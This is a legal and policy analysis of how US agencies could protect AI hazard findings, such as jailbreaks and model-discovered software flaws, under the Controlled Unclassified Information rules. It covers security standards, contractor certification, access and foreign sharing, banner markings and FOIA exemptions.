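The government could fill these gaps by adding categories to the Registry. The General Services Administration's *CUI Guide* (2024) explains that a new category needs a corresponding authority that provides for protecting the information. If no such authority exists, someone has to write it.

The authority for a CUI category can come from the executive branch as well as Congress. National Archives' *ISOO Notice 2026-07* (2026) lists the US Code, the Code of Federal Regulations and memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) as examples of suitable authorities. OMB is part of the White House, so a memorandum from it could be the fastest way to establish a permanent category. Commerce could instead issue a regulation, if a statute gave it the power to do so. An internal CAISI policy would not be enough, because it would not be government-wide.

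Executive Order 14409 is close to being an authority already, but its confidentiality terms do not clearly cover what testers discover. An agency could propose the order to ISOO as an authority, though a memorandum that named AI hazard findings would be much safer.

If an agency wants to use an existing law, regulation or government-wide policy that the Registry doesn't yet include, its senior official for CUI submits it to ISOO under section 2002.8(c)(7) of the CUI rules. If a proposed law, regulation or policy would create or change a category, the same official coordinates the draft with ISOO under section 2002.8(c)(8). For CAISI, this would be an official at the Commerce Department. If ISOO approves the category, it publishes it in the Registry, and agencies can then use it. A 2018 notice, summarized in the National Archives' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) Guidance*, gives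 the detailed procedure and remains in force.

Defining the category would be the hard part. If it covered any finding an agency considered dangerous, it would bring back much of the discretion that the CUI program was meant to remove, and officials could use it to hide results that merely embarrassed a developer or the government. A category limited to working attack methods would be easier to defend but would leave out some early warnings that developers might share only in confidence.

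An agency that cannot wait for a permanent authority can ask for a provisional category. ISOO created this option after agencies proposed several types of information that seemed to deserve protection but had no legal basis for it. National Archives' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) Notice 2013-01* (2013) acknowledged that the drafters of the 2010 order had not anticipated this gap. Under that notice, provisional approval was only a placeholder for planning. The agency had to promise to complete a regulation or policy within 12 months, though ISOO could extend the deadline. The category stayed out of the Registry until the regulation or policy was complete.

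The 2018 notice that replaced it also lets an agency ask ISOO for permission to protect sensitive information provisionally while the agency develops a suitable law, regulation or policy. ISOO added nine provisional categories to the Registry on 26 September 2018, less than three weeks after the approval date on the Homeland Security vulnerability category. All nine were still listed in March 2026, including the one for operations security, even though a permanent category for operations security had followed in April 2020.

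Commerce could therefore request a provisional category for AI hazard findings now, and the 2018 example suggests that ISOO could approve and publish it within weeks. The legal basis would be weaker, because the regulation's definition of CUI requires an authorizing law and provisional categories are for information that doesn't have one yet. A smaller step might be to extend an existing category. In August 2021, ISOO added provisional authorities to the health information category, and it could perhaps do the same for the information systems vulnerabilities category, with wording that covers ways to bypass an AI model's safeguards.

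## How CUI must be protected without a secure facility

Once an agency marks a finding as CUI, an engineer at an AI company can read it at an ordinary desk, as long as nobody unauthorized can see the screen. *§ 2002.14 Safeguarding*, the National Archives' rule on protecting CUI, requires "reasonable precautions" against unauthorized disclosure. It also requires agencies to give authorized people timely access, so a precaution that kept a software maintainer from reading about a flaw for a month would defeat part of the rule's purpose. An agency may protect CUI with the measures it uses for classified information, but it doesn't have to.

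### Rooms, mail and shredders

Authorized holders of CUI must set up and use a "controlled environment," which the Code of Federal Regulations defines as any space the holder considers to have adequate physical or procedural controls, such as barriers or managed access. A company could therefore decide that a floor with badge readers is adequate, and the CUI rule doesn't require a government inspector to approve it first. The company must also take reasonable care that unauthorized people, including employees, can't see the document or overhear a discussion of it. That would be hard to ensure if staff discussed a working attack in a busy open-plan office.

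Outside that environment, the holder must keep the document under direct control or behind at least one physical barrier, such as a locked desk drawer. Secret documents, by contrast, must stay in a government-approved safe or vault, or in an approved storage room that has an alarm or that someone inspects every four hours, under 32 CFR Part 2001, the government's directive on classified information.

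Senders may use the US Postal Service or any commercial delivery company for CUI. The rule recommends automated tracking but does not require it. Secret documents may also be mailed within the United States, but only by registered or express mail and inside two opaque layers, and the directive forbids dropping them in a street mailbox. Top Secret documents may not be mailed.

The rules for CUI and classified information are most alike on destruction. Agencies must destroy CUI so that nobody can read, decipher or recover it, and they may use any method approved for classified information. Because many printers and scanners keep copies of what they process, the CUI rule also requires holders to make sure that a machine doesn't retain CUI, or to wipe it afterwards. For an AI hazard finding, locating every electronic copy would probably be harder than destroying the copies, since engineers who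 discuss a flaw in a chat channel also leave it in the channel's backups.

### Government computers and company computers

Most AI hazard findings will exist mainly as files, so the rules for computer systems matter more than the rules for physical storage. The CUI rule uses the rating system in FIPS 199, a federal standard that sorts information by the harm a breach would cause. A "moderate" rating is for serious harm, and a "high" rating is for severe or catastrophic harm, including loss of life. The rule requires at least a moderate rating for CUI Basic, the kind of CUI that follows the uniform default rules.

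A working method for making a virus more dangerous belongs at the high level under the standard's test. CAISI could store its own copy at that level, but it could not require a company to do the same without the company's agreement.

The rule divides computer systems into federal and non-federal. A federal information system is one that an agency runs, or that someone else, such as a cloud company hosting the agency's test database, runs on its behalf. CAISI can impose the same requirements on such a host as on its own machines. Those requirements come from NIST SP 800-53, the government's catalogue of security controls. But if CAISI sends a finding to a developer so that the developer can repair its own model, the developer's laptops and servers are non-federal systems.

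Agencies may not treat non-federal systems as if they were federal ones. A software company also uses its network for other customers and purposes, so it would be unreasonable to make it rebuild everything to government specifications because it received one report. Agencies must use NIST SP 800-171 for non-federal systems, unless the authorizing law sets its own security rules or an agreement sets a higher level.

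A company can meet SP 800-171 on computers connected to the internet, whereas Secret information can cross public networks only with NSA-approved encryption. So a developer could often handle CUI in its existing offices and networks after improving them, but would need a separate system for Secret files.

### What SP 800-171 requires

NIST based SP 800-171 on its moderate-level controls for federal systems. It removed controls that only the government needs, that have little to do with confidentiality, or that it expected companies to have anyway. It grouped the remaining requirements into families such as access control, incident response and physical protection.

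Most of the requirements in Revision 2, the version that defense contractors use, are what a competent security team would want anyway. A company must give system access only to authorized users and require a second proof of identity besides a password for network logins. It must keep logs that let it trace actions to individual people, and fix software flaws in a timely manner. It must also escort visitors and use encryption modules validated to a federal standard when encrypting CUI to protect its confidentiality.

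The company must also screen people before giving them access to systems that contain CUI. This screening is much less demanding than a security clearance. The standard requires no federal investigation and leaves the decision to the employer, so a company could screen an engineer in days.

NIST has revised the standard three times, and different rules refer to different versions.

| Version | Published | Families | Requirements | Where it applies |
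|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | June 2015 | 14 | 109 | The CUI rule |
| Revision 1 | December 2016 | 14 | 110 | Some older contracts |
| Revision 2 | February 2020 | 14 | 110 | Defense contracts |
| Revision 3 | May 2024 | 17 | 97 | The proposed government-wide contract rule |

As of June 2026, the CUI rule in the Code of Federal Regulations still incorporated NIST's 2015 text, with updates to January 2016. The National Archives must publish a notice in the Federal Register before it can enforce another edition. But a company's duties come from its contract or agreement, which can name a newer version. In Revision 1, NIST added the requirement for a written plan describing how the company secures its systems.

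Revision 3 is a bigger change. It has fewer requirements, mainly because NIST merged some, and it adds families on planning, buying systems and services, and supply-chain risk. It also leaves some details to agencies, such as how quickly a company must act. An agreement on AI hazard findings should therefore specify which revision applies and fill in those details, or the parties may find out after a breach that they had different standards in mind.

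### Protection above moderate

An agency and a company can agree on protection above the moderate level. NIST SP 800-172 (2021) provides 35 extra requirements they can adopt for CUI connected with critical programs or high-value assets. NIST wrote it to counter advanced persistent threats, which are skilled, well-funded attackers who stay inside a network for a long time. Most of these attackers work for states.

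SP 800-172 assumes that an attacker may already be inside a company's network. The company might have to staff a security operations center around the clock, search the network for hidden intruders, and isolate its most sensitive systems from the rest. Two people would have to approve some especially critical operations. The standard also includes measures to mislead attackers, such as planting false information.

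For a biological finding, CAISI and a developer could choose extra requirements suited to a small set of very dangerous files. Isolation would be an obvious choice, since perhaps a dozen people need the details. The same terms would be hard to impose on hundreds of companies that need to fix a software flaw, and many would refuse or take months to comply.

### How the rules reach a company

The CUI rule binds companies only through agreements, so each of these standards applies to a company only if a contract or similar document requires it. Defense contracts have the most developed arrangement, under which DFARS 252.204-7012 requires contractors that handle sensitive defense information to follow SP 800-171 and to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. The clause originally required the version of the standard that was current when the Pentagon invited bids. In May 2024, shortly before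 NIST published Revision 3, the Pentagon fixed the requirement at Revision 2.

For years the Pentagon mostly took contractors' word that they complied, so it created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program to check. According to the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), if a contract has a CMMC requirement, officials may not award it to a company without a current passing assessment. When the Department of War (the Pentagon's current name) issued the rule, it explained the program's three levels: Level 1 covers ordinary contract information, Level 2 covers CUI and uses SP 800-171, and Level 3 adds 24 requirements from SP 800-172 for the most sensitive programs.

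The first phase, which let companies assess themselves, began on 10 November 2025, when the contract rule in the Federal Register (2025) took effect. The second phase, due a year later, would have made many companies that handle CUI hire an accredited outside assessor, but the Pentagon suspended it on 13 July 2026. Officials blamed the cost to small businesses, and the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said there were too few assessors to meet the deadline, according to Lopez (2026), in *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) reports that contracting officers also had to remove outside assessments from existing contracts and open solicitations.

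The program therefore remains in its first phase. According to the Department of War, a company at Level 2 assesses itself against the 110 requirements every three years and confirms its compliance every year. It can pass conditionally with some requirements unmet, but must meet them within 180 days. The government still carries out selected assessments itself, and the duty to protect CUI hasn't changed.

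Cost estimates for CMMC vary widely because they cover different things. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, a CSIS analysis, reports the Pentagon's estimate that a first outside assessment at Level 2 would cost a small company about $102,000. About $31,000 of that would go to the assessor and the rest to preparation and staff time. The Pentagon left out the cost of the security measures themselves, reasoning that contractors handling CUI should have had them since 2017. The Small Business Administration's figure, which the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) gives as about $593,800 per small firm, appears to include much of that cost.

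An AI developer with a large security team could afford either sum. The small company that maintains a hospital's scheduling software might not be able to, and it would still pay most of the cost if the Pentagon abolished outside assessments. Contractors seem to agree that outside assessments aren't the main expense. *CMMC Pause*, a summary of press reporting by the security vendor Hive Systems, describes 997 responses to the Pentagon's request for comments. Respondents often complained about software licenses, specialized systems, and uncertainty over which information needed protection, although some also objected to the cost of assessors.

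Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that a Pentagon task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes by late October. According to Hive Systems, the options included clearer CUI markings, a move to Revision 3 and a narrower restart of the second phase. The Pentagon had not adopted any of them.

### The proposed rule for all agencies

Outside defense, no standard contract clause yet applies SP 800-171 to federal contractors generally. The government proposed one on 15 January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025), more than eight years after the CUI rule appeared. Industry complained about the proposal, particularly its requirement to report suspected incidents within eight hours.

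The government published a revised proposal on 23 June 2026 as part of a larger rewrite of its purchasing rules. The law firm Wiley describes it in *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Framework as Part of Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2026). Contractors would have to meet Revision 3 and report actual incidents within 72 hours, and agencies could add requirements from SP 800-172 for critical programs or high-value assets. For each purchase involving CUI, the agency would identify the CUI on a standard form. A contractor that found what looked like unmarked CUI would have to tell the agency within 72 hours and protect the information until the agency decided whether it was CUI.

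That form would help engineers who today may not know that their test results are CUI. The rule was still pending in October, according to *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish* (Starks, 2026). Procurement lawyers told Starks that it could arrive by the end of 2026 and probably would before President Trump's term ends. Some industry groups still wanted more time, and the Aerospace Industries Association asked for 30 days to report an incident. Within 30 days, an attacker could use a stolen software flaw against hospitals that had not fixed it.

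Even a final rule would not cover many of the companies that handle AI hazard findings. It would exempt purchases of ready-made commercial products, which might include a standard chatbot subscription. It would apply only to procurement, and the early CAISI agreements were memoranda of understanding about voluntary testing. CAISI could copy the rule's terms into those agreements, and perhaps already has.

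A company that falsely tells the government it meets these standards risks a lawsuit for fraud. That risk gives companies a reason to assess themselves honestly, but it doesn't help a company that mistakenly believes its network is secure.

### Putting CUI into AI tools

AI developers use their own models for much of their engineering, so they will want to use them to investigate and fix the problem a hazard finding describes. In Notice 2026-01, dated 30 March 2026, ISOO (2026) prohibited federal agencies' own personnel from entering CUI into an AI system connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to an environment that doesn't meet the standards for CUI. ISOO's September 2026 guidance lists the notice among the policies agencies should comply with.

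Taken literally, the last part of the ban prohibits connections to environments that do meet the CUI standards, so ISOO evidently left out a "not". The ban is also unclear about whether an internet connection alone rules out an otherwise secure system. If it does, agencies could hardly use any commercial model on CUI. The military seems to take a less strict view. Its GenAI.mil platform, which offers models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, is certified for CUI, according to CDO Magazine.

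The notice also distinguishes AI systems by how they handle information. An "open" system keeps taking in new data and may learn from its users, while a "closed" one stays fixed until its operators change it. A third kind takes in outside information but doesn't pass on what the user types. This third kind suits CUI best, because a model that learned from a confidential finding might repeat it to someone not authorized to see it.

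The ban makes it hard to test whether a fix works. Suppose CAISI has marked a jailbreak prompt as CUI, and the developer says it has fixed the problem. To check, a tester has to type the prompt into the new model, which probably runs on the developer's servers, outside CAISI's control. Under the strict reading, the notice forbids the test. The sensible solution is for the developer to agree to run the model in an environment that meets the CUI standards, though ISOO should confirm that this is enough.

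ISOO addressed the notice to agencies, so the notice doesn't directly bind a developer's engineers. But if the developer has agreed to follow SP 800-171, the standard covers any of the developer's systems that process CUI, including the servers that run its coding assistant. The developer would have to secure those servers, control who can read the conversation logs, and keep the logs out of future training data.

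### Whether moderate protection can stop a foreign state

States have repeatedly stolen unclassified defense data from contractors. In January and February 2018, Chinese government hackers took 614 gigabytes of data from a US Navy contractor, The Washington Post reported that June. The data included plans for a supersonic anti-ship missile for submarines. It was on the contractor's unclassified network, although officials said that parts of it might count as classified if combined.

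In February 2022 the FBI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned that Russian state hackers had been targeting American defense contractors for at least two years. The hackers obtained sensitive unclassified information, including export-controlled technology, and took hundreds of documents in one 2021 break-in. These companies had security clearances for other work, but the clearances did not protect the files on their ordinary networks.

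Attackers sometimes need little effort to steal sensitive data. In a smaller theft in 2016, an intruder took about 30 gigabytes from an Australian contractor with around 50 employees, including restricted but unclassified data on the F-35 fighter. An official of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, later said that the company had one person running its computers, left a year-old flaw unfixed and used default passwords such as "admin". The agency did not identify the attacker.

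These cases are not good evidence that SP 800-171 fails when a company follows it. The Australian company was violating the standard's most basic requirements, and the Russian hackers often relied on weak passwords and unpatched software. The Navy contractor lost its data only weeks after the Pentagon's compliance deadline at the end of 2017, and public reports did not establish whether it had complied. Auditors have found poor compliance among defense contractors generally. George Mason University's *CMMC Phase 2 Delay* (2026) notes that self-assessment is not the same as independent assessment, which the Pentagon has postponed.

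Moderate protection probably wouldn't keep out a capable intelligence service that badly wanted a particular file. NIST wrote SP 800-172 because the basic standard isn't enough against the most skilled attackers. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, a policy research institute, described five security levels that AI developers can use to protect a model's weights, the numbers someone would have to steal to copy the model. The second level should stop most opportunistic attacks by professional hackers, and the third should stop criminal groups and insiders. Only the fourth should withstand routine operations by the leading state hacking organizations, and only the fifth should withstand their top-priority operations.

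The RAND scale doesn't translate directly into CUI standards. A company that met every requirement in SP 800-171 would probably be closer to the second level than the fourth, because the standard doesn't require the isolation, insider defenses and constant testing that the higher levels involve. Also meeting SP 800-172 would bring the company closer to those higher levels.

A written finding is also harder to protect than model weights in one respect. Weights are enormous files, so a developer can limit how much data leaves its servers and may notice a theft in progress. A jailbreak might fit in a single email, and someone who has read it can leak it from memory. Sharing the finding adds to the risk because a spy can target whichever recipient company has the weakest network. Classification would reduce that risk partly through better security and partly by preventing most of those companies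 from receiving the finding.

This weakness matters more the longer a finding has to stay secret. A flaw in hospital software is dangerous until the hospitals install the patch, which might take weeks, and keeping the details from criminals during that time is valuable even if a foreign state gets them. A method for making a virus more dangerous may still be useful to an attacker in twenty years, so moderate protection on a company's ordinary network is too risky for that kind of finding.

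## Who may receive CUI without a clearance

The general CUI rule doesn't require a recipient to hold a security clearance. Before sending a finding to an engineer at a software company, an agency has to consider what the engineer will do with it, whether the law that authorizes the CUI category allows the disclosure, and whether the agency has put a special limit on sharing that document. This suits AI hazard findings because most people who can act on them work outside the government. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) says the vast majority of American AI security experts do, and warns that existing clearance procedures are too slow to bring them in during a crisis.

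### The access test

Under section 2002.16 of the Code of Federal Regulations, agencies "should" permit access to CUI when four conditions are met. Access must comply with the law, regulation or policy that established the CUI category, and it must further a lawful government purpose. No limited dissemination control may restrict it, and no other law may prohibit it.

A lawful government purpose is any activity that the US government authorizes or recognizes as within its own legal authority or that of a body outside the executive branch, such as a local police force. This may not cover a private company repairing its own product. But the company's purpose may not matter. Executive Order 14409 told agencies to help find software flaws and coordinate patches, so reporting a flaw to the company that can patch it furthers the government's own purpose. Giving the write-up to a salesperson at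 the same company who wanted to use it to embarrass a competitor would not further a lawful government purpose.

The sender must reasonably expect that each recipient has a lawful government purpose, is authorized to receive the information, and has a basic understanding of how to handle it, but doesn't have to investigate each one. Companies can also receive CUI from other companies. The maintainer of a hospital program could therefore send the write-up to the outside firm that built the faulty component, unless a marking or authorizing law prevents it.

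Without a clearance requirement, the recipient's purpose almost entirely determines who may receive most CUI, so the system relies heavily on each holder to judge that purpose honestly.

### What is lost without a clearance

A background investigation looks for reasons someone might betray a confidence. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* lists foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability among the factors in the government's guidelines. The government also keeps checking people after it clears them. An AI company's screening under NIST SP 800-171 can be much shallower, and if an engineer runs up large debts two years after being hired, the company may never find out.

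A developer could vet its staff more thoroughly. Just Security proposes, mainly for export control, that AI companies match the vetting to the harm an employee could do. For most staff, companies would only check immigration status and search government lists for their names. People who run biological or cyber tests would also face questions about their contacts with certain countries, and the few who could copy a model's weights would face the strictest checks. California law makes this harder because an employer that uses an outside investigator's report must describe the inquiry to the candidate in writing, get written permission, and let the candidate request a copy.

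The nondisclosure agreement for classified information also binds the individual, whereas a CUI agreement usually binds only the engineer's company. To fill this gap, ISOO offers agencies an optional personal agreement, the National Archives' *Non-Disclosure Agreement* (2020). The signer initials the relevant CUI categories, confirms they have been trained, and agrees to report any unauthorized disclosure they learn about. These duties last as long as the information remains controlled, even after the signer's access ends. The government can ask a court to block a disclosure and can claim any royalties from one that breaks the agreement. The template preserves existing whistleblower rights, including the right to report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

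According to ISOO's *CUI Notice 2020-03* (2020), agencies may modify the nondisclosure agreement template, and a signed agreement binds the signer to the extent the law allows. CAISI could therefore easily restore the personal promise of confidentiality, since a dozen engineers could sign in an afternoon.

CAISI would probably need support in the authorizing law before it could require a federal background check for everyone who reads a CUI Basic document, because section 2002.22 bars agencies from using agreements to impose handling requirements that the CUI program doesn't permit. Some statutes on unclassified information do provide for background checks.

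### Sharing with and without an agreement

Agencies should, "whenever feasible", sign a formal agreement with a company before sharing CUI. The agreement can take any form the agency head approves, but it must include at least three terms: the company must handle CUI under Executive Order 13556, the CUI regulation and the Registry; misuse is subject to the penalties in applicable laws, regulations and government-wide policies; and the company must report any failure to follow the handling rules to the agency that sent the information.

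ISOO's *CUI Notice 2018-01* (2018) recommends that agreements also name the CUI categories involved, where the work will happen, the computer systems the company will use, and any requirements for destroying the information afterwards. For an AI hazard finding, the destruction term should mention chat logs and test copies.

When an agency can't get an agreement but its mission requires it to share the information anyway, it must tell the recipient that the government "strongly encourages" it to protect the CUI under the program's rules, and that the same protections should accompany the CUI if the recipient passes it on. This encouragement creates no legal duty, so a hospital that forwards the details of a flaw to a large mailing list has broken no promise to the government.

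No agency could negotiate agreements with thousands of hospitals in the week after a model finds a flaw in their software. A sensible approach would be to send the full write-up to the software's maintainer under an agreement and give the hospitals an uncontrolled notice of which feature to switch off. The AI cybersecurity clearinghouse could also sign agreements with its regular members in advance.

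The head of an agency, or its senior official for CUI, can waive CUI requirements in "exigent circumstances", including when the agency shares information with companies. The agency must still tell recipients that the information is CUI and arrange some other way to protect it. The regulation doesn't define exigent circumstances, so the waiver power is potentially much broader than the emergency exception for classified information.

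Agencies don't need an agreement to share CUI with Congress, including its committees and offices. The same exception covers courts, the Government Accountability Office when it is doing its official work, and people who receive information through a FOIA request. A congressional committee's uncleared staff could therefore read CAISI's report on a dangerous model in their own office. The exception doesn't require CAISI to send the report, but CAISI couldn't use the lack of an agreement to justify refusing.

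### Limited dissemination controls

An agency can restrict who may receive a particular piece of CUI by applying an approved marking called a limited dissemination control. The National Archives' *Limited Dissemination Controls* page defines ten of them.

| Marking | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| NOFORN | US citizens only; no foreign governments, and no foreign or international organizations |
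| FED ONLY | Executive branch employees and members of the US armed forces |
| FEDCON | The FED ONLY group, plus federal contractors who need the information for their contract |
| NOCON | No federal contractors, but state, local and tribal employees may receive it |
| DL ONLY | Only the people and organizations on an attached list |
| REL TO | The foreign countries or international organizations named in the marking, along with the United States |
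| DISPLAY ONLY | The named foreign countries or organizations may see the information but not keep a copy |
| RELIDO | Foreign recipients approved by a senior disclosure official; only some intelligence agencies may use this marking |
| Attorney-Client | The attorney, the attorney's agents and the client, unless the agency's leaders decide otherwise |
| Attorney-WP | The same group, for an attorney's work product, unless the responsible attorney permits more |

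The two attorney markings apply only to information in the Registry's legal privilege category. They could cover a government lawyer's advice about whether to release a jailbreak, but not the jailbreak itself.

FEDCON would let CAISI share AI findings only with companies that have contracts to do a job for the government or sell it something, not with every company it works with. A memorandum of understanding on voluntary testing probably doesn't count as such a contract. A developer that sells a chatbot to the Pentagon is a contractor, but FEDCON would let it receive a finding only to carry out that contract, not to fix the model for its other customers.

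DL ONLY usually fits better. CAISI could list the software maintainer, two AI developers and a few named engineers, and add others as the repair goes on. The list replaces any other dissemination control on the document, but it can't override limits set by law.

Only the designating agency, which determines that the information is CUI, may apply these controls. If a developer writes "FED ONLY" at the top of its virus report and emails it to CAISI, the label does not impose the control. CAISI decides how to mark its own copy, and the developer can only request a marking. The developer's leverage comes before it sends the report, because submission is voluntary and it can withhold the report until CAISI agrees on who will see it.

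CAISI couldn't agree to every request to limit who receives a finding. An agency may use a dissemination control only if it furthers a lawful government purpose or if a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits it. An official who still has significant doubt after checking the agency's policy should not apply the control. A developer that wants to keep a finding from its rivals for commercial reasons would need to show that the restriction also serves the public, perhaps because companies would otherwise stop reporting.

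### A banner marking for an AI finding

Suppose CAISI writes up a flaw that a model has found in a scheduling program used by both private hospitals and federal agencies. It wants to send the details to the program's maintainer and two AI developers. A correct banner for the top of each page would be:

**CUI//ISVI//DL ONLY**

"CUI" is the control marking required in every banner, although an agency may use "CONTROLLED" instead. "ISVI" is the category marking listed on the National Archives' *Information Systems Vulnerability Information* page. That category is CUI Basic, so CAISI needs to include "ISVI" only if its agency's policy requires category markings on Basic information. "DL ONLY" means readers must check the attached list before sharing the document.

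ISOO's *CUI Marking Handbook* (2016) uses double slashes to separate the three parts of the banner and a single slash to separate two categories or two dissemination controls. If the write-up also contained CUI Specified, its category would come before "ISVI" with the prefix "SP-", to warn readers that special handling rules apply.

The first page must also identify the designating agency, because the banner doesn't. A line such as "Controlled by: CAISI, Department of Commerce" is enough. The National Archives guidance of September 2026 requires a specific date or event for decontrol. The event must be foreseeable, and any authorized holder must be able to verify it. "Sixty days after the maintainer publishes a patch" would work well, because the hospitals would have time to install the patch and CAISI wouldn't have to contact every recipient again.

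The marking has to stay with the information as people share it. According to ISOO's *CUI Marking 101*, anyone who forwards an email containing CUI must keep the banner and encrypt the email.

### A rival AI developer

Suppose CAISI finds a style of prompt that defeats the safeguards on one developer's model and expects it to work on a rival's too. Warning the rival would further CAISI's work on AI security, and nobody at the rival would need a clearance to receive the warning.

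The category an official at CAISI chooses for the finding could decide whether the rival gets the warning in a day or not at all. If the finding counts as information systems vulnerability information, which is CUI Basic, the default rule encourages sharing. If it counts as the first developer's proprietary business information, CAISI may need that developer's consent. CAISI could reduce this problem by describing the attack without naming the first developer or revealing how its model works.

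CAISI's unpublished testing agreements may already contain the terms needed to share CUI with the developers that signed them. A smaller developer without an agreement would have to sign one or receive the finding with the government only encouraging it to protect the information. In either case, a rival developer's engineers could use the finding to repair their own model, but its marketing department should not receive it.

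### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI models, could help CAISI confirm a dangerous result. There is no blanket ban on giving CUI to foreign recipients, and the CUI rule allows CAISI to share the result with the institute if doing so furthers a lawful purpose of the US government.

The regulation puts the institute in a separate group, "foreign entities", which also includes private companies abroad, such as a German firm that maintains hospital software. When an agency makes an agreement with a foreign entity, it should encourage the entity to follow the CUI rules as far as possible, but it can decide how much to explain. The agency must use CUI markings and not invent a separate system for the exchange.

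The September 2026 guidance seems stricter. It requires agreements with foreign entities to follow the regulation's paragraph on formal agreements, under which the other party must comply with the American executive order, the CUI regulation and the Registry. A British government body might well refuse to promise that. The guidance can't change the regulation, so the more flexible approach should still be available, but a cautious official at CAISI might hesitate to use it until ISOO clarifies the point.

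CAISI could mark the shared document "CUI//ISVI//REL TO USA, GBR". The United States comes first, followed by the other countries' three-letter codes in alphabetical order. If CAISI used DISPLAY ONLY instead of REL TO, it could show the document to British testers without letting them keep a copy, but that would help them little if they were trying to reproduce a long and complicated attack. Both markings require the agency to follow its established foreign disclosure procedures, which could take time.

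NOFORN would shut the institute out completely. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, argues that the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models, which cut off allied users overnight, gave other countries more reason to develop their own AI. The article is about access to models, not findings, but if American agencies routinely marked AI findings NOFORN, allied institutes would also have less reason to share theirs.

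### Foreign nationals on a developer's team

The general access test has no citizenship requirement. An Indian engineer at an American developer can read CUI Basic for the same reasons as an American colleague. If the agency adds the NOFORN marking, the engineer can't receive the information in any form. NOFORN excludes everyone who isn't a US citizen, including permanent residents who have lived in the United States for decades.

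About 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023, according to an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology cited in Just Security. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) used a sample of 675 researchers with papers at a top AI conference in 2019. Among those at US institutions, 31% had earned their first degree in the United States and 27% in China. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025) reported that all 11 researchers Meta first named to its Superintelligence Lab were immigrants. Lawfare puts the foreign-born share of Silicon Valley's college-educated tech workers, a broader group, at roughly 70%.

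These figures don't show how many people NOFORN would exclude, because many immigrants become US citizens. There is much less data on citizenship. The Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report* (2025) found that non-citizens earned 59% of the AI-relevant doctorates that American universities awarded in 2022, compared with 11% of the bachelor's degrees. But some of those graduates will have left the country, and others will have become citizens. The Economic Innovation Group's *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance* estimates that holders of the H-1B, a temporary visa for skilled workers, make up 4.3% of the American AI workforce. That estimate leaves out permanent residents and people on other visas, so the full non-citizen share must be higher. Just Security notes that company-level figures on foreign talent are not public.

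Excluding even a few people could slow a repair if one of them was the engineer who knew the faulty code best. The company would have to keep the finding out of chat channels and code repositories that non-citizens can read. It might also have to restrict the patch, because an experienced engineer can often work out a flaw from the code that fixes it.

With a dissemination list, CAISI could approve engineers by name, including a trusted Canadian and leaving out Americans who have no part in the repair. The Canadian might still need an export license if export law covers the finding.

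## CUI, public records requests and voluntary submissions

If a developer sends CAISI a report on a dangerous model, a competitor or an attacker could request a copy under FOIA. Anyone can request a federal agency's records without giving a reason, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. None of the exemptions covers information simply because it is marked CUI.

### How a CUI marking affects a request

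Section 2002.44 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires an agency to decide a FOIA request based on what the record contains and whether an exemption applies, regardless of whether the record is CUI. If a reporter requests a CAISI memo marked "CUI" at the top of every page and no exemption applies, CAISI must release it. The same principle applies to other disclosure laws.

Agencies may not cite FOIA as a ground for CUI control. Otherwise, an official could mark a memo as CUI because it might be exempt from disclosure, then treat the marking as proof that it was. But if a separate statute exempts a type of information from disclosure, an agency can cite that statute both to control the information as CUI and to refuse a request for it.

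Releasing a record under FOIA doesn't necessarily end the CUI controls on it. If CAISI released a report to a newspaper under FOIA and the newspaper published it, CAISI could still have to protect its own copy. The controls end only when CAISI decontrols the report or releases it through its official public process, although an agency can adopt a policy that treats every FOIA disclosure as a public release.

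The CUI rule also doesn't change whistleblower protections. Federal law generally protects a government employee who reveals a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, unless the information is classified or a law specifically prohibits the disclosure. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an agency's regulation is not a "law" for this purpose. The case concerned an air marshal who had told a reporter about plans to remove marshals from overnight flights. The CUI rule is also a regulation, so a CAISI tester who revealed that officials were ignoring a dangerous model would probably be protected if only the CUI rule forbade the disclosure. The tester would be at more risk if the disclosure included a developer's business secrets, because a statute, the Trade Secrets Act, protects those.

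### Dangerous information has no exemption of its own

Until 2011, agencies often relied on Exemption 2, which covers "internal personnel rules and practices", to withhold unclassified information that they said would help someone break the law or attack a facility. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), a man had asked for maps and data showing how far an explosion would reach at a naval weapons depot in Washington State. The Supreme Court held that Exemption 2 covers only personnel matters, and pointed the Navy to other exemptions and to classification.

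To withhold an unclassified method for making a virus more dangerous, an agency therefore needs an exemption written for some other purpose. Even then, it must usually foresee that release would harm the interest the exemption protects, and it must release any part of the record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt material. CAISI might have to release a report's general conclusions with the laboratory steps blacked out.

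### Classified findings and findings that other statutes protect

FOIA Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. Under Executive Order 13526, an agency can classify a record after someone has requested it, provided a senior official directs this document by document. CAISI could therefore treat a finding as CUI and classify it later if someone requested it. But by then dozens of uncleared engineers might have the finding on their laptops, and they would lose the right to read it once it was classified.

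Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. That statute must either leave the agency no discretion over withholding or specify the criteria for withholding or the types of information to withhold. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026) lists the statutes that courts have accepted, and several could cover AI hazard findings.

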